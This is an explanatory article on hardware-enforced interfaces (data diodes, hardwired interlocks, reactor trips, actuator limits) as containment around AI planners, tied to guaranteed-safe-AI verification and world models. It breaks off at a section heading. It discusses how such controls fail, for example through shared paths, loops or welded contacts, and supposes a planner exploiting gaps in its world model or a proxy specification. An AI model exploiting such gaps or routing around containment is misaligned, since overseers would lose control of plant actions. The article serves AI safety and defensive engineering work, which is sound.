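# Hardware-enforced narrow interfaces: data diodes, interlocks and restricted actuators as limits on AI planners

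## What is a hardware-enforced interface, and why put one around an AI planner?

A hardware-enforced interface connects a machine to whatever controls it, and uses wiring, optics or mechanics to impose fixed limits that no command sent through it can change. Chemical works, power stations, lifts and industrial robots all have such interfaces. Engineers fitted most of them to guard against human mistakes and faulty control programs, not AI. One line of AI safety research aims to prove mathematically that an AI system's plans are safe, but such a proof holds only for a mathematical description of the world. If the real machine behaves differently from that description, a physical limit might reduce the resulting harm.

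### The parts of a controlled machine

A microwave oven has a controller, an actuator and a plant. The controller chooses the commands sent to a machine. In the oven, the controller is the person at the keypad and the electronics behind it. In other systems, it may be an operator at a desk, an ordinary program or an AI planner. An actuator turns a command into a physical effect. The oven's actuator is the magnetron, an electron tube that produces the microwaves. The actuator works on the plant, which is the engineers' word for any physical process under control, such as soup warming in the oven.

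Microwaves can heat body tissue just as they heat food, and heavy exposure can cause burns and cataracts, according to *Microwave Ovens*, a guide by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The oven must therefore not run with its door open. *Performance Standards for Microwave and Radio Frequency Emitting Products*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires every oven to have at least two working interlocks. An interlock is a device that prevents or stops an action unless a physical condition holds, and here the condition is a closed door. At least one of the two must be impossible to operate with any part of the human body. The failure of any single component must leave at least one interlock working, and if a required interlock does fail, a monitor must disable the oven until someone repairs it. A user can enter full power on the keypad at any time, but the oven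 should produce no microwaves while the door is open.

### Direction, timing and amount

The door interlock limits when an actuator may act. Two other kinds of limit control which way information flows and how much an actuator may do.

A data diode is a link whose hardware can carry data in one direction only. A power station's operators may want one so they can send temperature readings to an office network without letting anything in the office reach the turbines. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, recommends this pattern for AI used with operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. The plant pushes data outward, and the AI system analyses it without standing access to the plant's network. The AI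 system can then give advice, but a person or another system has to act on it.

A trip, which is closely related to an interlock, is an automatic shutdown that a protection system triggers when a limit is crossed. Both depend on a fail-safe state, which a system enters when it loses power or signal. Designers choose this state because they expect it to be safe. In many nuclear reactors, for example, gravity drops the control rods into the core when active control is lost.

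Actuator limits are the bluntest kind of hardware limit. They cap the force, speed, range or choice of commands available to a controller. The oven's magnetron and power supply have a maximum output, and the keypad can select only some fraction of it. Similarly, the leakage standard allows no more than 5 milliwatts per square centimetre to escape throughout the oven's life, measured 5 centimetres from its outer surface. The metal walls and door seals have to meet that limit whatever program is running.

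An interlock passes the controller's commanded power to the actuator while the door is shut and passes zero otherwise. An actuator limit passes the commanded power or a fixed maximum, whichever is smaller. A data diode that points out of the plant removes the path the command would have taken. The interlock needs a switch that reflects the door's true position. The actuator limit needs no information about the plant, so it applies even when more power would be harmless.

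### Limits in code and limits in metal

A manufacturer could also write the door rule in software, with a few lines in the oven's control program that read a sensor and keep the magnetron from starting while the door is open. The two designs would usually behave identically, but they differ in their trusted base, the parts that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold.

Software limits can be very effective. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) studied PocketFlow, a small framework through which language models take actions on a computer. They modelled the AI as an oracle that might return any action on a fixed list, sensible or malicious, and gave a machine-checked proof that the framework would let through only effects that complied with a stated policy. The result does not depend on how clever or well-intentioned the AI is. It does depend on several things the proof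 takes on trust, including the policy itself, the proof-checking tool and compiler, a small piece of connecting code, and the assumption, called effect exclusivity, that everything the AI can affect passes through the verified interface. The proof does not cover bugs in the Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware, all of which are large layers. They cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that went undiscovered for nearly a decade and let a program gain privileges it should not have had.

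The trusted base of a door switch is a latch, a spring, some contacts and the wiring around them. An inspector can list these parts on one page and test the switch by opening the door, and no software update can change it. The main argument for hardware enforcement is that so few things have to go right. It doesn't depend on whether each hardware part is more reliable than a comparable piece of code.

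Hardware interlocks do fail. Britain's *Incident of Open Door Microwave Oven Operation Caused by a Loose Connector*, an old FDA letter to manufacturers, describes an oven in which a bare connector worked loose, touched the next terminal and welded itself there. Current then bypassed every interlock, and the oven ran with its door open. The manufacturer examined more than 2,500 unsold ovens, and the FDA concluded that the case was isolated. A later letter in the same FDA file describes a more instructive failure, in which a laboratory worker heated corrosive chemicals in a household oven and the vapours ruined both interlock switches and the monitor switch. Two devices that each fail one time in a thousand will fail together one time in a million only if their failures are independent, and here the same vapours reached all three switches. An interface that relies on a few trusted parts therefore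 also relies on the conditions those parts need to work.

Many devices mix the two kinds of enforcement. A unidirectional gateway combines a one-way link with software on both sides, and some vendors use the term even more loosely. Many industrial protection systems run programmed logic. Memory protection in a computer, which Moon and Varshney cite as an example of a fail-safe, is a circuit that enforces boundaries set by the operating system. For a mixed device, it helps to trace the particular limit to the parts that enforce it and check whether the controller's commands can reach any of them. For example, a robot's top speed may be set by its gearbox or by a number in a settings file, and the brochure may not distinguish between the two.

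### What guaranteed safe AI guarantees

Operators of industrial plants already have a reason to limit what AI systems control. CISA and its partners wrote that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology (OT), because they can fabricate plausible but false answers. They also wanted any AI-controlled process to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation. A planner that could prove each of its plans safe would largely address the concern about reliability.

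*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a family of methods for producing such proofs. The methods share three components. The world model describes mathematically how the plant and its surroundings respond to actions. The safety specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier establishes, to some quantified standard, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. At best, it produces a formal proof. Otherwise, it may give an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computing. A planner whose plans carry a proof of this kind is a verified planner.

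For the oven, the world model might be a set of equations that give the food's temperature as a function of power and time. The specification might be that the contents of the cup never leave it. The verifier would take a proposed heating schedule and prove that the contents stay in the cup for every starting temperature and every quantity of water in some range. Testing could check only some of these cases. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this the main advantage of proof over the trials and adversarial testing that AI developers mostly rely on. The world model also allows the specification to cover outcomes. Without one, a verifier can relate an AI system's outputs to its inputs but cannot determine whether an output would hurt anybody.

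Under this definition, the world model should include all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification, and should overstate them where feasible. If a valve takes between one and two seconds to close, a cautious model might allow for anything from half a second to three. Dalrymple and colleagues say the detail required depends on the specification and the setting, so the model need not cover the whole world. They rank the options from a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, through causal models that human experts have fully audited, up to models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics. A single system may use strong models for its sensors and weaker ones for the people nearby. For the people, the model can list a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must check.

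The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme along these lines since 2024. In the original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple envisaged models that would cover all the causal pathways by which an AI system deployed for a given task might do harm, and teams of people who would audit those models. The programme has since changed course, and ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) names a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a first demonstration. It would protect power grids, water systems and similar infrastructure, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now cross the internet. The firewall would be a narrow interface in software, protecting links that used to be narrow because of how they were wired. In the revised plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann expects that as proofs become easier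 to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

The world model is the largest of those assumptions. A verified planner's proof is about the model, so it applies to the real oven only so far as the oven behaves as modelled. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to quantify this gap. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model will be safe in reality over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. Over a thousand steps, that minimum is about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand, and 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million.

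### What a hard search does to a gap in the model

The bound needs an ε that holds for the steps the planner actually takes. If an engineer estimates ε from records of normal operation, the estimate covers only the situations human operators usually create, and the planner's steps may lead outside them.

A plan can be proved safe in a model and still be dangerous if the model is too simple. For example, water heated by itself in a clean cup in a microwave oven can pass its boiling point without bubbling, then erupt when somebody lifts the cup or adds coffee. The FDA has received reports of serious burns from this. Suppose a planner has to have the water as hot as possible whenever its owner comes back, and its model assumes that water always boils at 100°C. The obvious plan is to keep heating, because in the model this produces only a little steam. The verifier would pass that plan with a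 correct proof.

Nothing in this example requires malice or even much intelligence, though more intelligence could make it worse. A planner that imitates ordinary recipes will seldom choose a plan in the region where the model is wrong. One that examines millions of candidates and keeps the best will tend to favour any plan that a gap in the model makes look better than it is, and automated optimisers have already exploited physics that their designers left out. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the general point that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action appear acceptable, so safety analysis has to follow predictions through to the decisions they influence. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar argument about specifications, which is that a measurable proxy for harm may track real harm well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises against the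 proxy.

They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both points seem right. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form no auditor can read, while the verifier works from a less accurate one.

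The two remaining remedies are to improve the model, here by adding superheated water to it, and to restrict the deployment so that fewer of the model's omissions matter. For example, a mechanical timer that cut the power after two minutes would prevent many eruptions even if nobody knew about superheating. Somebody would still have to choose the time limit, and a small cup needs less time than a large jug. The limit would also stop the oven from cooking food that takes longer, such as a chicken.

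Dalrymple and colleagues propose a version of the second remedy in which the specification requires the system to stay within the conditions where the underlying physical theory is known to be accurate. But the verifier would have to check that requirement using the same world model. They also recommend a monitor that checks for signs that the model is wrong, and a backup controller that can then bring the plant to a safe state. The backup is needed because simply switching off the main controller can be dangerous, as it would be for a self-driving car in traffic. The monitor can respond only after something observable has gone wrong, whereas a mechanical stop is in place from the start.

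According to the paper, the guarantee holds under any containment method, provided the verifier and the world model together establish that the specification is met. But the paper also describes the AI system's inability to act on the world directly as a core feature of the approach, because the verifier must approve each output. Something has to enforce that approval, even when the world model is wrong. Wiring, optics and mechanics are candidates, because the parts that must be trusted are few enough to inspect. They also have faults of their own and make the system less useful. When does a physical limit make the proof more trustworthy?

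## How does a data diode make traffic one-way, and what does it guarantee?

The data diode is the simplest limit to analyse because it works without any information about the plant. If a link can carry data only from a plant to a planner, nothing the planner produces can reach the plant along that link, however wrong the planner's world model is. This guarantee depends on a few optical parts, and it covers only the direction in which data travels, not what the data contains.

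### One transmitter, one receiver

An ordinary fibre-optic connection consists of two one-way links. Each end has a transmitter, which turns electrical pulses into flashes of light, and a receiver, which turns the flashes back into pulses. One strand of glass runs from the first computer's transmitter to the second computer's receiver, and another runs the opposite way. A data diode keeps one strand and leaves out the other. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou, 2022) describes the usual construction, in which the manufacturer removes the transmitter from one side and the matching receiver from the other. Software on the receiving side can still compose a reply, but that side has no transmitter to send it through the fibre.

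An administrator can also set a firewall to pass traffic in one direction only, but the firewall's rules are software, and an attacker who finds a flaw in that software may be able to rewrite the rules. Story and den Besten (2026) give this as the main argument for diodes in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, and add that AI is speeding up the discovery of such flaws. According to Chan and Zhou, most diodes contain no firmware, or so little that engineers can formally verify it.

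Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000, but Story and den Besten built one from parts that cost about $70 in spring 2025. They used two media converters, which are small boxes that connect copper network cable to optical fibre, one as the sender and the other as the receiver. Between them they put a splitter, which divides a beam of light in two. One output led to the receiver, and the other looped back into the sender's receiving port. The loop was necessary because Ethernet equipment negotiates a connection before it transmits data, and the negotiation fails without returning light. They covered the receiver's unused transmitting port with electrical tape.

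An ordinary two-way cable also connected the two test computers, so that the sender could start each trial on the receiver automatically, and both computers were connected to the campus network. These extra connections were harmless in an experiment about lost data, but a plant with the same wiring would get no protection from its diode, because the diode's guarantee depends on effect exclusivity, just as a software proof does.

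### Replacing the acknowledgement

Most network software relies on replies. Under TCP, a protocol that many websites and industrial systems use, the sender requests a connection, waits for the receiver to accept, and confirms before sending any data. The receiver acknowledges the data that arrives, and the sender resends anything that goes unacknowledged. Over a diode, the connection request arrives but the acceptance cannot return, so the sender gives up before sending any data. Finding the receiver's hardware address also normally takes a request and a reply, so Story and den Besten had to enter it by hand for some of the programs they tested.

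A unidirectional gateway works around this with a proxy, a program that stands in for a distant computer, on each side of the diode. In the design Chan and Zhou describe, the plant's computer opens an ordinary TCP connection to the proxy next to it. That proxy acknowledges each message and passes the contents through the diode in packets that need no reply. The second proxy then delivers the contents to the destination over a separate TCP connection. Any reply from the destination stops at the second proxy. An acknowledgement therefore shows only that a message reached the first proxy, and the message may still be lost after that.

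The receiver can't request a lost packet again, so the sender has to transmit spare data in advance. The simplest method is to send everything twice, but error-correcting codes are more efficient. Suppose the sender transmits two packets, A and B, followed by a third containing A ⊕ B, which has a 1 wherever A and B differ and a 0 wherever they match. If B is lost, the receiver can rebuild it, because A ⊕ (A ⊕ B) = B, and it can recover A the same way. This protects against the loss of any one packet using three packets, whereas sending A and B twice takes four. With *k* data packets and *m* repair packets, the most efficient codes can rebuild the data after the loss of any *m* packets.

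How well a spare copy protects against loss depends on the pattern of losses. Packets sent close together tend to get lost together, so the sender needs to leave a gap between the original and the copy.

### Where the lost packets went

Story and den Besten sent a billion bits of random data at a time through their diode and checked whether the received copy matched. On Linux, they used a minimal program they had written to identify which packets were missing. Of the missing packets, 99.99 per cent had crossed the fibre and reached the receiving computer, but the receiving program had been too slow to collect them.

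Arriving packets wait in a buffer, which by default holds 213 kilobytes on Linux. At a gigabit per second, that much data arrives in under two milliseconds. If the program stops reading for longer than that to write out data it already has, the buffer overflows and the operating system discards the excess. Reading and writing in separate threads greatly reduced the problem. Slowing the sender down, which earlier guides had recommended, did not always help. When a single thread did both jobs, 99.61 per cent of transfers succeeded at full speed but only 32.62 per cent at 500 megabits per second. About one packet in 50 million was lost for other reasons.

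Story and den Besten also tested three existing programs. Netcat, a general-purpose tool that comes with Ubuntu Linux, has no defence against packet loss, and 93.89 per cent of its transfers succeeded. UDPcast and lidi both use error-correcting codes, and both were unreliable until the researchers changed the programs' default settings. Pydiode, which they wrote, transmits a run of 100 packets and then repeats the run, so a single cluster of up to 100 losses cannot remove both copies of a packet.

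| Program on Linux | Protection against loss | Successful transfers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | None | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| lidi, default setting | Repair data equal to 2% of the original | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi, adjusted | Repair data equal to 50% of the original | 100% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast, adjusted | 32 repair packets per 128 data packets, with a speed cap | 100% | 3.98 s |
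| pydiode | Everything sent twice | 100% | 2.35 s |

The perfect scores for lidi and UDPcast cover 10,000 transfers each, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. The failures that did occur were easy to miss from the sending side. When a lidi transfer failed, the receiving program kept waiting, and one UDPcast receiver waited for hours until somebody ran the sender again. A plant that relied on such a link would need an alarm on the receiving side that goes off when readings stop. It is unclear whether the expensive products do better, because their vendors do not publish reliability figures.

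### Two guarantees from one direction

A diode can lose data without weakening its guarantee, which concerns influence in the other direction. Let *x* be the state of the network on the sending side and *y* the state of the network on the receiving side. Let *u* and *v* stand for everything else that affects each of them. Their next states are then

*x*′ = *f*(*x*, *u*)

*y*′ = *g*(*y*, *x*, *v*)

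The sending side affects the receiving side, so *x* appears in *g*. The diode keeps *y* out of *f*, so the sending side follows the same course whatever happens on the receiving side. Nobody watching the sending side can therefore learn anything about *y*, which protects confidentiality, and nobody who controls *y* can change *x*, which protects integrity.

Armed forces mostly wanted confidentiality. The Bell-LaPadula model, which David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula set out in a 1973 report for the research organisation MITRE, forbids anyone to read material above their own security level or to write to a level below it. A diode that points from an open network into a secret one enforces this rule. Staff on the secret side can import documents, but nothing can leave through the link. As Story and den Besten note, the data stays confidential even if an attacker has taken over the secret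 system, because the attacker's software cannot send out what it finds.

The Biba model applies the same reasoning to integrity. Less trustworthy systems must not influence more trustworthy ones, so the diode only lets data leave the system that needs protection. At the power station that sends readings to its office, an attacker who controls every office computer still cannot send the turbines a command through the diode.

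Both results assume that nothing in *u* depends on *y*. If somebody in the office phones the control room about the readings, the call feeds *y* back into *f* and the assumption fails.

The data diode came out of computer security research aimed at military uses. Fred Cohen proposed "digital diodes" for provably correct information networks in 1988. In the 1990s, Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO) developed optical versions, and Malcolm Stevens described one in *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (1999). The US Naval Research Laboratory tried a less strict design called the Network Pump, which lets acknowledgements travel back from the secret side. This makes delivery more reliable, but compromised software on both sides could communicate by varying the delay before each acknowledgement. Later proposals would add a reverse channel to industrial diodes,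 but Chan and Zhou consider it highly uncertain that such a device would keep its advantage over a firewall.

### What the direction leaves open

A diode that brings documents into a secret network can also bring in malware. The malware cannot send data back through the diode, but it can delete or corrupt files. For this reason, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2021) lists both content filters and diodes as common parts of systems that move data between networks of different sensitivity. These filters usually depend on software, and can stop only the harmful content they recognise.

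When the diode only lets data out of a plant, the equivalent problem is a false reading. If a sensor fails, or an attacker has compromised a device inside the plant, the diode will carry the wrong numbers to whoever is analysing them. The diode also does not protect devices inside the plant from one another. Much of the grid equipment that Chan and Zhou discuss cannot check who sent a command, so one compromised device can send commands to its neighbours even when the diode is working.

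The software at each end can also lose, delay or garble data, but it cannot reverse the flow, so keeping traffic one-way still requires trusting only a few optical parts. Accurate delivery requires trusting much more, including the software. Pydiode has 1,887 lines of code, UDPcast has 7,709, and Lidi has 3,592 of its own but relies on another 887,355 from other projects.

Some diodes have reached the highest assurance level under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Certification Report* (2022) on two models from ST Engineering defines the product as a gateway that ensures one-way transmission at the physical layer. That definition covers only the direction of traffic, so a buyer who also needs the data to be complete, accurate and free of malware has to look for evidence elsewhere.

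### What nuclear regulators require

Nuclear power stations are among the main civilian users of diodes. The binding US rule requires their operators to provide "high assurance" that digital systems for safety, security and emergency preparedness are adequately protected against cyberattack. Operators must also have several layers of defence and a security plan that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has approved. People in the industry sometimes say that US regulators require diodes, but the rule is broader than that.

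The NRC recommends diodes in Regulatory Guide 5.71, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*, which it describes as giving an acceptable way to meet the rule. The guide is not a regulation, and operators may comply by other means. According to a June 2026 audit by the agency's inspector general (NRC OIG, 2026), plants typically base their plans on either Revision 1 of the guide or an equivalent document from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body. But operators must maintain their approved plans, so a diode that the guide recommends can become an obligation at a plant whose plan includes it.

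The guide divides a plant's computers into five nested levels, roughly like the site's physical zones, which run from public areas to the most heavily protected rooms. In the NRC's 2022 draft of Revision 1, Level 4 is the innermost and holds the safety and security systems. Data may flow from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, but not back. The draft's preferred way to enforce this is a link that uses no software, with the transmitter at the more secure level and the receiver at the less secure one.

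The draft then says that a diode alone is not adequate protection, because attacks can also arrive through suppliers, portable media, wireless connections or people on site. Equipment behind a diode still counts as indirectly connected, so operators have to trace its connections. Software updates also have to get in, and the draft says operators should check that they contain no known malware and have not been altered on the way. Unknown malware could pass both checks.

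Under the draft, operators should also block communications from a lower level to a higher one unless they justify an exception and analyse its risk. A diode has no setting to allow exceptions, so the operator would have to add another path, and the guarantee would no longer cover the connection as a whole.

NRC staff and the agency's advisers have disagreed about when to check for one-way hardware. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Uni-Directional Communications (Not Implemented in Software) From High Safety to Lower Safety* (2021) asked for checks while a reactor is being designed. In response to an earlier request, the staff had said that their review guidance could not impose specific designs, and they treated one-way links as a matter for the later cybersecurity review. The committee objected that the networks might be ready for manufacture by then, and that adding a diode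 could require a licence amendment. It also pointed out that two recent reactor designs, NuScale and APR-1400, already used one-way hardware, and that a widely used software firewall had been found to contain a backdoor.

Gavrilas (2023), in *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1*, told the commissioners that the new edition, published on 3 February 2023, refers designers to a second guide on computers in safety systems and discusses how to use the two together. The cross-reference makes designers more likely to consider diodes early, but it falls well short of the check the committee wanted.

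The NRC released a draft of Revision 2 on 23 June 2026, along with a proposed overhaul of its security rules (*Draft Regulatory Guides*, 2026). The agency's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), a schedule from February, gave 23 November 2026 as the target date for the final rule.

### Diodes in the electricity grid

Grid operators want diodes for a different reason, the age of their equipment. Substations contain decades-old control devices, many of which lack the computing power to run modern encryption. Chan and Zhou describe a diode as a way to connect a network of such devices to newer systems without exposing it. Readings flow out and join data from smart meters and car chargers, giving planners a fuller picture of the load, but a compromised charger cannot send a false command back.

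If the analysis suggests a change, a person has to pass it on. Chan and Zhou regard this as less than ideal, and they find diodes too restrictive where the grid needs two-way data flow. For those cases they propose a monitor inside the old network that detects false commands and neutralises their effects. This allows automatic control, but it relies on the monitor to recognise false commands and respond in time, whereas a diode lets no commands in.

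Grid rules appear to leave the choice to the operator. Utilities in North America must follow security standards called NERC CIP. OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode* says these standards allow firewalls, and that a utility with a unidirectional gateway can avoid some of the other requirements. It also says the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends such gateways for sending data out of industrial networks. NIST's guide is advice, and Coleman, of the diode maker Owl Cyber Defense, describes it as treating gateways as one layer among several. OPSWAT's summary of the grid rules deserves some caution, because the company also sells these products and its page says that Regulatory Guide 5.71 "mandates" isolation, which overstates what the NRC says about its own guide.

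### Where a diode can sit around a planner

Suppose a power station wants an AI planner to reduce wear on its turbines. The station could install a diode that passes data only from the turbine network to the planner, and give the planner an ordinary connection to the office network. The planner could then monitor temperatures and vibration, predict which bearing will fail and recommend a lower speed, but nothing it produced could reach the turbines through the diode. In the notation above, the turbines are *x* and the planner is part of *y*. This guarantee doesn't depend on a world model or a proof about the planner's plans, and it would hold even if the planner were badly trained or under an attacker's control.

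CISA and its partners recommend this pattern, in which the planner can only advise. Waiting for an engineer to act on its advice may be fast enough for a worn bearing, which gives weeks of warning, but not for a fault that develops in seconds. The diode also doesn't keep the plant's data private, since the planner can pass it on to the office and beyond.

If privacy matters more, every link can carry data only to the planner, so that it could receive turbine readings, maintenance manuals and weather forecasts but send nothing to any network. This would suit a planner that works with secret data, or one whose developers do not want its output to circulate unchecked. To make use of the planner, somebody would still have to read its screen in person, and would then carry information out. Harmful material could also still get in. A forged maintenance manual might lead the planner to give bad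 advice, even though the planner could not reply to the forger.

Reversing the diode, so that the planner can send commands but receives no readings, would protect the planner instead of the plant. The planner could still do anything to the plant that its commands allowed. It would also be unable to see the effects of those commands, and most control depends on measuring the result of one action before choosing the next.

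A planner that acts on what it sees therefore needs a path in each direction. The GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, notes in its security manual that networks with diodes need separate paths for incoming and outgoing data. Two opposed diodes each do what their makers promise, but together they form a loop in which the planner and the plant affect each other. *y* is then again an input to *f*, and the pair provides neither guarantee.

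Separating the paths still has some value, because engineers can make the command path much narrower than the data path. The Australian guidance mentions links that carry only fixed-format messages. If each message to the turbines were a single byte giving a target speed, the planner could choose among only 256 values at a time. But at one message a minute, it could still send any of 256^60 sequences in an hour, which is more than 10^144. A diode on the command path would carry any of them, including those that damaged the turbines, so protecting the turbines requires something that can block a command.

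## How does a hardwired interlock stop a machine whatever its controller commands?

A hardwired interlock can stop a machine because the power that drives the machine passes through contacts that the controller cannot close by itself. More has to work in an interlock than in a data diode, because a sensor must detect a physical condition and contacts that may have stayed closed for months must open.

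### From the door switch to the motor

A mixer in a food factory might have an electric motor and a hinged guard over its blades. The motor draws mains power through a contactor, a heavy relay made of a coil, a set of contacts and a spring. Current in the coil creates a magnetic field that holds the contacts together, so the motor has power. When the current stops, the spring pushes the contacts apart, cutting power to the motor.

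The coil gets its current from a separate low-voltage circuit, which runs in series through a fuse, a switch on the guard door and an output of the controller. Opening the door separates the switch's contacts. The coil loses its current, the contactor springs open and the motor loses power. The motor stays off even if the controller keeps commanding full speed, because the controller's output can't send current to the coil while the door switch is open.

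The circuit also has a start button. Let *D* be 1 when the door is shut, *C* be 1 when the controller commands the mixer to run, *S* be 1 while somebody presses the button, and *K* be 1 when the contactor is closed. The contactor's next state is then

*K*′ = *D* AND *C* AND (*S* OR *K*)

*K* appears on the right because a small extra contact keeps the circuit complete after the operator releases the button. If *D* is 0, *K*′ is 0 whatever the other three values are, and an engineer can check all eight combinations of those values by hand. Shutting the door again does not restart the mixer, because *K* is now 0 and somebody has to press the button.

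In the usual design, a cut wire, a blown fuse or a dead supply removes the coil's current and stops the motor. The drawback is that a loose terminal can halt production. If the circuit were instead wired so that opening the door sent current to a coil that pulled the contacts apart, it would behave the same way in working order. But a cut wire would then leave the mixer running with no means of stopping it, and nobody would know until the door opened.

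The interlock can still fail dangerously. A short circuit can carry current around the door switch, as the loose connector did in the FDA's microwave oven case, and workers sometimes bypass guards on purpose. A heavy current can also weld the contactor's contacts together. To guard against welding, designers put two contactors in series and mechanically link a small monitoring contact to each, so that the monitoring contact cannot close while its contactor is welded shut. If one contactor welds, the other still stops the motor. Because the start circuit runs through both monitoring contacts, the mixer will not start again until somebody repairs the fault.

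A machine's blades keep spinning after the interlock cuts the power. If they take four seconds to stop and a worker can reach them in one, the worker can lose a finger even when the circuit works perfectly. Such a machine needs a lock that holds the guard shut until the blades are still. A hoist needs a brake that a spring applies when the power fails, since its load would otherwise drop. Some shutdowns have made matters worse, so cutting the power is fail-safe only for plants that are safe without it.

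Large installations may have too many doors and operating modes for a simple chain of switches, so engineers use a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer. Checking its software is much harder than checking eight combinations, and replacing hardware interlocks with software went badly wrong in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) describes the access system at FAIR, a particle accelerator in Germany, where a PLC keeps people out of areas exposed to the beam. The program has too many configurations to test them all. Engineers at GSI, the laboratory that hosts FAIR, supplied the requirements, one team at CERN developed the program, and another CERN team checked it mathematically. The second team found discrepancies between the program and the requirements, which the project then corrected.

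### Blocking a start and forcing a stop

The mixer's door switch both prevents a start and stops a running motor. Many plants need separate devices for these jobs. In a gas furnace, for example, an interlock blocks ignition until a fan has run long enough to blow out any leftover gas. That interlock doesn't protect a furnace that is already burning. If the flame goes out while gas is still flowing, a flame detector has to shut the gas valve.

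An interlock that blocks a start usually leaves the plant as it was, so it can respond slowly. A trip acts on a process that is already moving, so it has to begin before the process reaches the dangerous point. Suppose the temperature in a vessel can rise by at most 2°C per second, the sensor, logic and valve together take three seconds to respond, and the sensor may read 1°C too low. The trip setting must then be at least 2 × 3 + 1 = 7°C below the dangerous temperature.

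The figure of 2°C per second is an assumption about how fast the vessel can heat, so even a hardwired trip relies on a very small world model. If a planner finds a combination of valve positions that heats the vessel at 4°C per second, the margin needs to be 13°C, and a trip set with a 7°C margin will operate too late even though every part of it works.

### How a reactor protection system decides

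*RIL-1101*, an NRC document on hazards in digital safety systems, describes nuclear reactor trips with redundant sensors and controls, electrically isolated and physically separated, that act before a safety limit is exceeded. The trip function itself is relatively simple combinatorial logic, though, according to Birla and Carte (2025) in *From abstract performance-based regulatory requirements to verifiable engineering requirements*. They work for the NRC but were giving their own views.

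A typical system has three or four channels that measure the same quantity, such as coolant pressure. Each channel has its own sensor and votes to trip if the reading is beyond a limit. Mirion (2026), which sells protection electronics, uses one module to make a partial trip decision from its field inputs and another to take a two-out-of-three vote and operate the equipment.

Voting is a compromise between missed trips and needless ones. Suppose the channels fail independently, and each has a one in 100 chance of failing to vote for a trip when it should and a one in 100 chance of voting for one when it shouldn't.

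| Votes needed | Chance of missing a real emergency | Chance of a needless trip |
|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| One out of two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Two out of three | About 1 in 3,400 | About 1 in 3,400 |
| Two out of four | About 1 in 250,000 | About 1 in 1,700 |

A fourth channel also lets technicians take one out of service for testing and still have a two-out-of-three vote.

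When enough channels signal a trip, breakers cut power to the control rods. In a pressurised water reactor, electromagnetic devices hold the rods above the core, so the rods fall when power is lost. A boiling water reactor pushes its rods up from below with stored hydraulic pressure, and the valves that release this pressure open when they lose power. In both designs, a power failure therefore also inserts the rods.

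The protection system has other jobs that lack this property. Its signals also start emergency functions such as core spray and safety injection, according to *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), a proposed NRC rule. Pumps generally need power to run, which is one reason nuclear stations keep batteries and diesel generators.

### Keeping protection apart from control

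A reactor also has an ordinary control system, which adjusts pressure, temperature and power from minute to minute. General Design Criterion 24, part of the US rules for power reactors, requires the protection system to be separate from this control system. According to NRC review guidance, the protection system must still meet its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence if any single control component or channel that the two systems share fails.

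The criterion allows some sharing, because it requires separation only "to the extent" needed for that result. Suppose one pressure sensor serves both the control system and one of four protection channels, and it sticks at a low reading. The control system may respond by raising the pressure, and the channel that shares the sensor will not vote to trip. One fault can therefore cause an emergency and disable part of the protection against it. Three good channels remain, so the protection system can lose one more and still get the two votes it needs. If it had only three channels in total, a second failure would leave one vote, which is too few.

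This separation would also apply to an AI planner that ran the reactor's control system. The planner could choose bad pressures, but it could not vote on the trip or hold the rods up after the breakers opened.

IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets out more detailed criteria for safety systems. US reactor applications filed since May 1999 must meet its 1991 edition, while many older plants may instead meet an earlier standard, IEEE 279. In December 2025 the NRC proposed adopting the 2018 edition, which adds a clause on common-cause failures, in which several channels fail for the same reason. Only the clause's first sentence, which requires designers to address such failures, would be binding. The NRC treats the rest as guidance on how to do so.

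The separation rule is not universal. Under NRC guidance, most research reactors and similar facilities can pose acceptably small risks without it, although high-power test reactors may need more. Separation can also weaken over time. Birla and Carte warn that risk analyses assume a power station's functions are independent, while networks and other shared resources increasingly connect them.

### How often an interlock fails when somebody needs it

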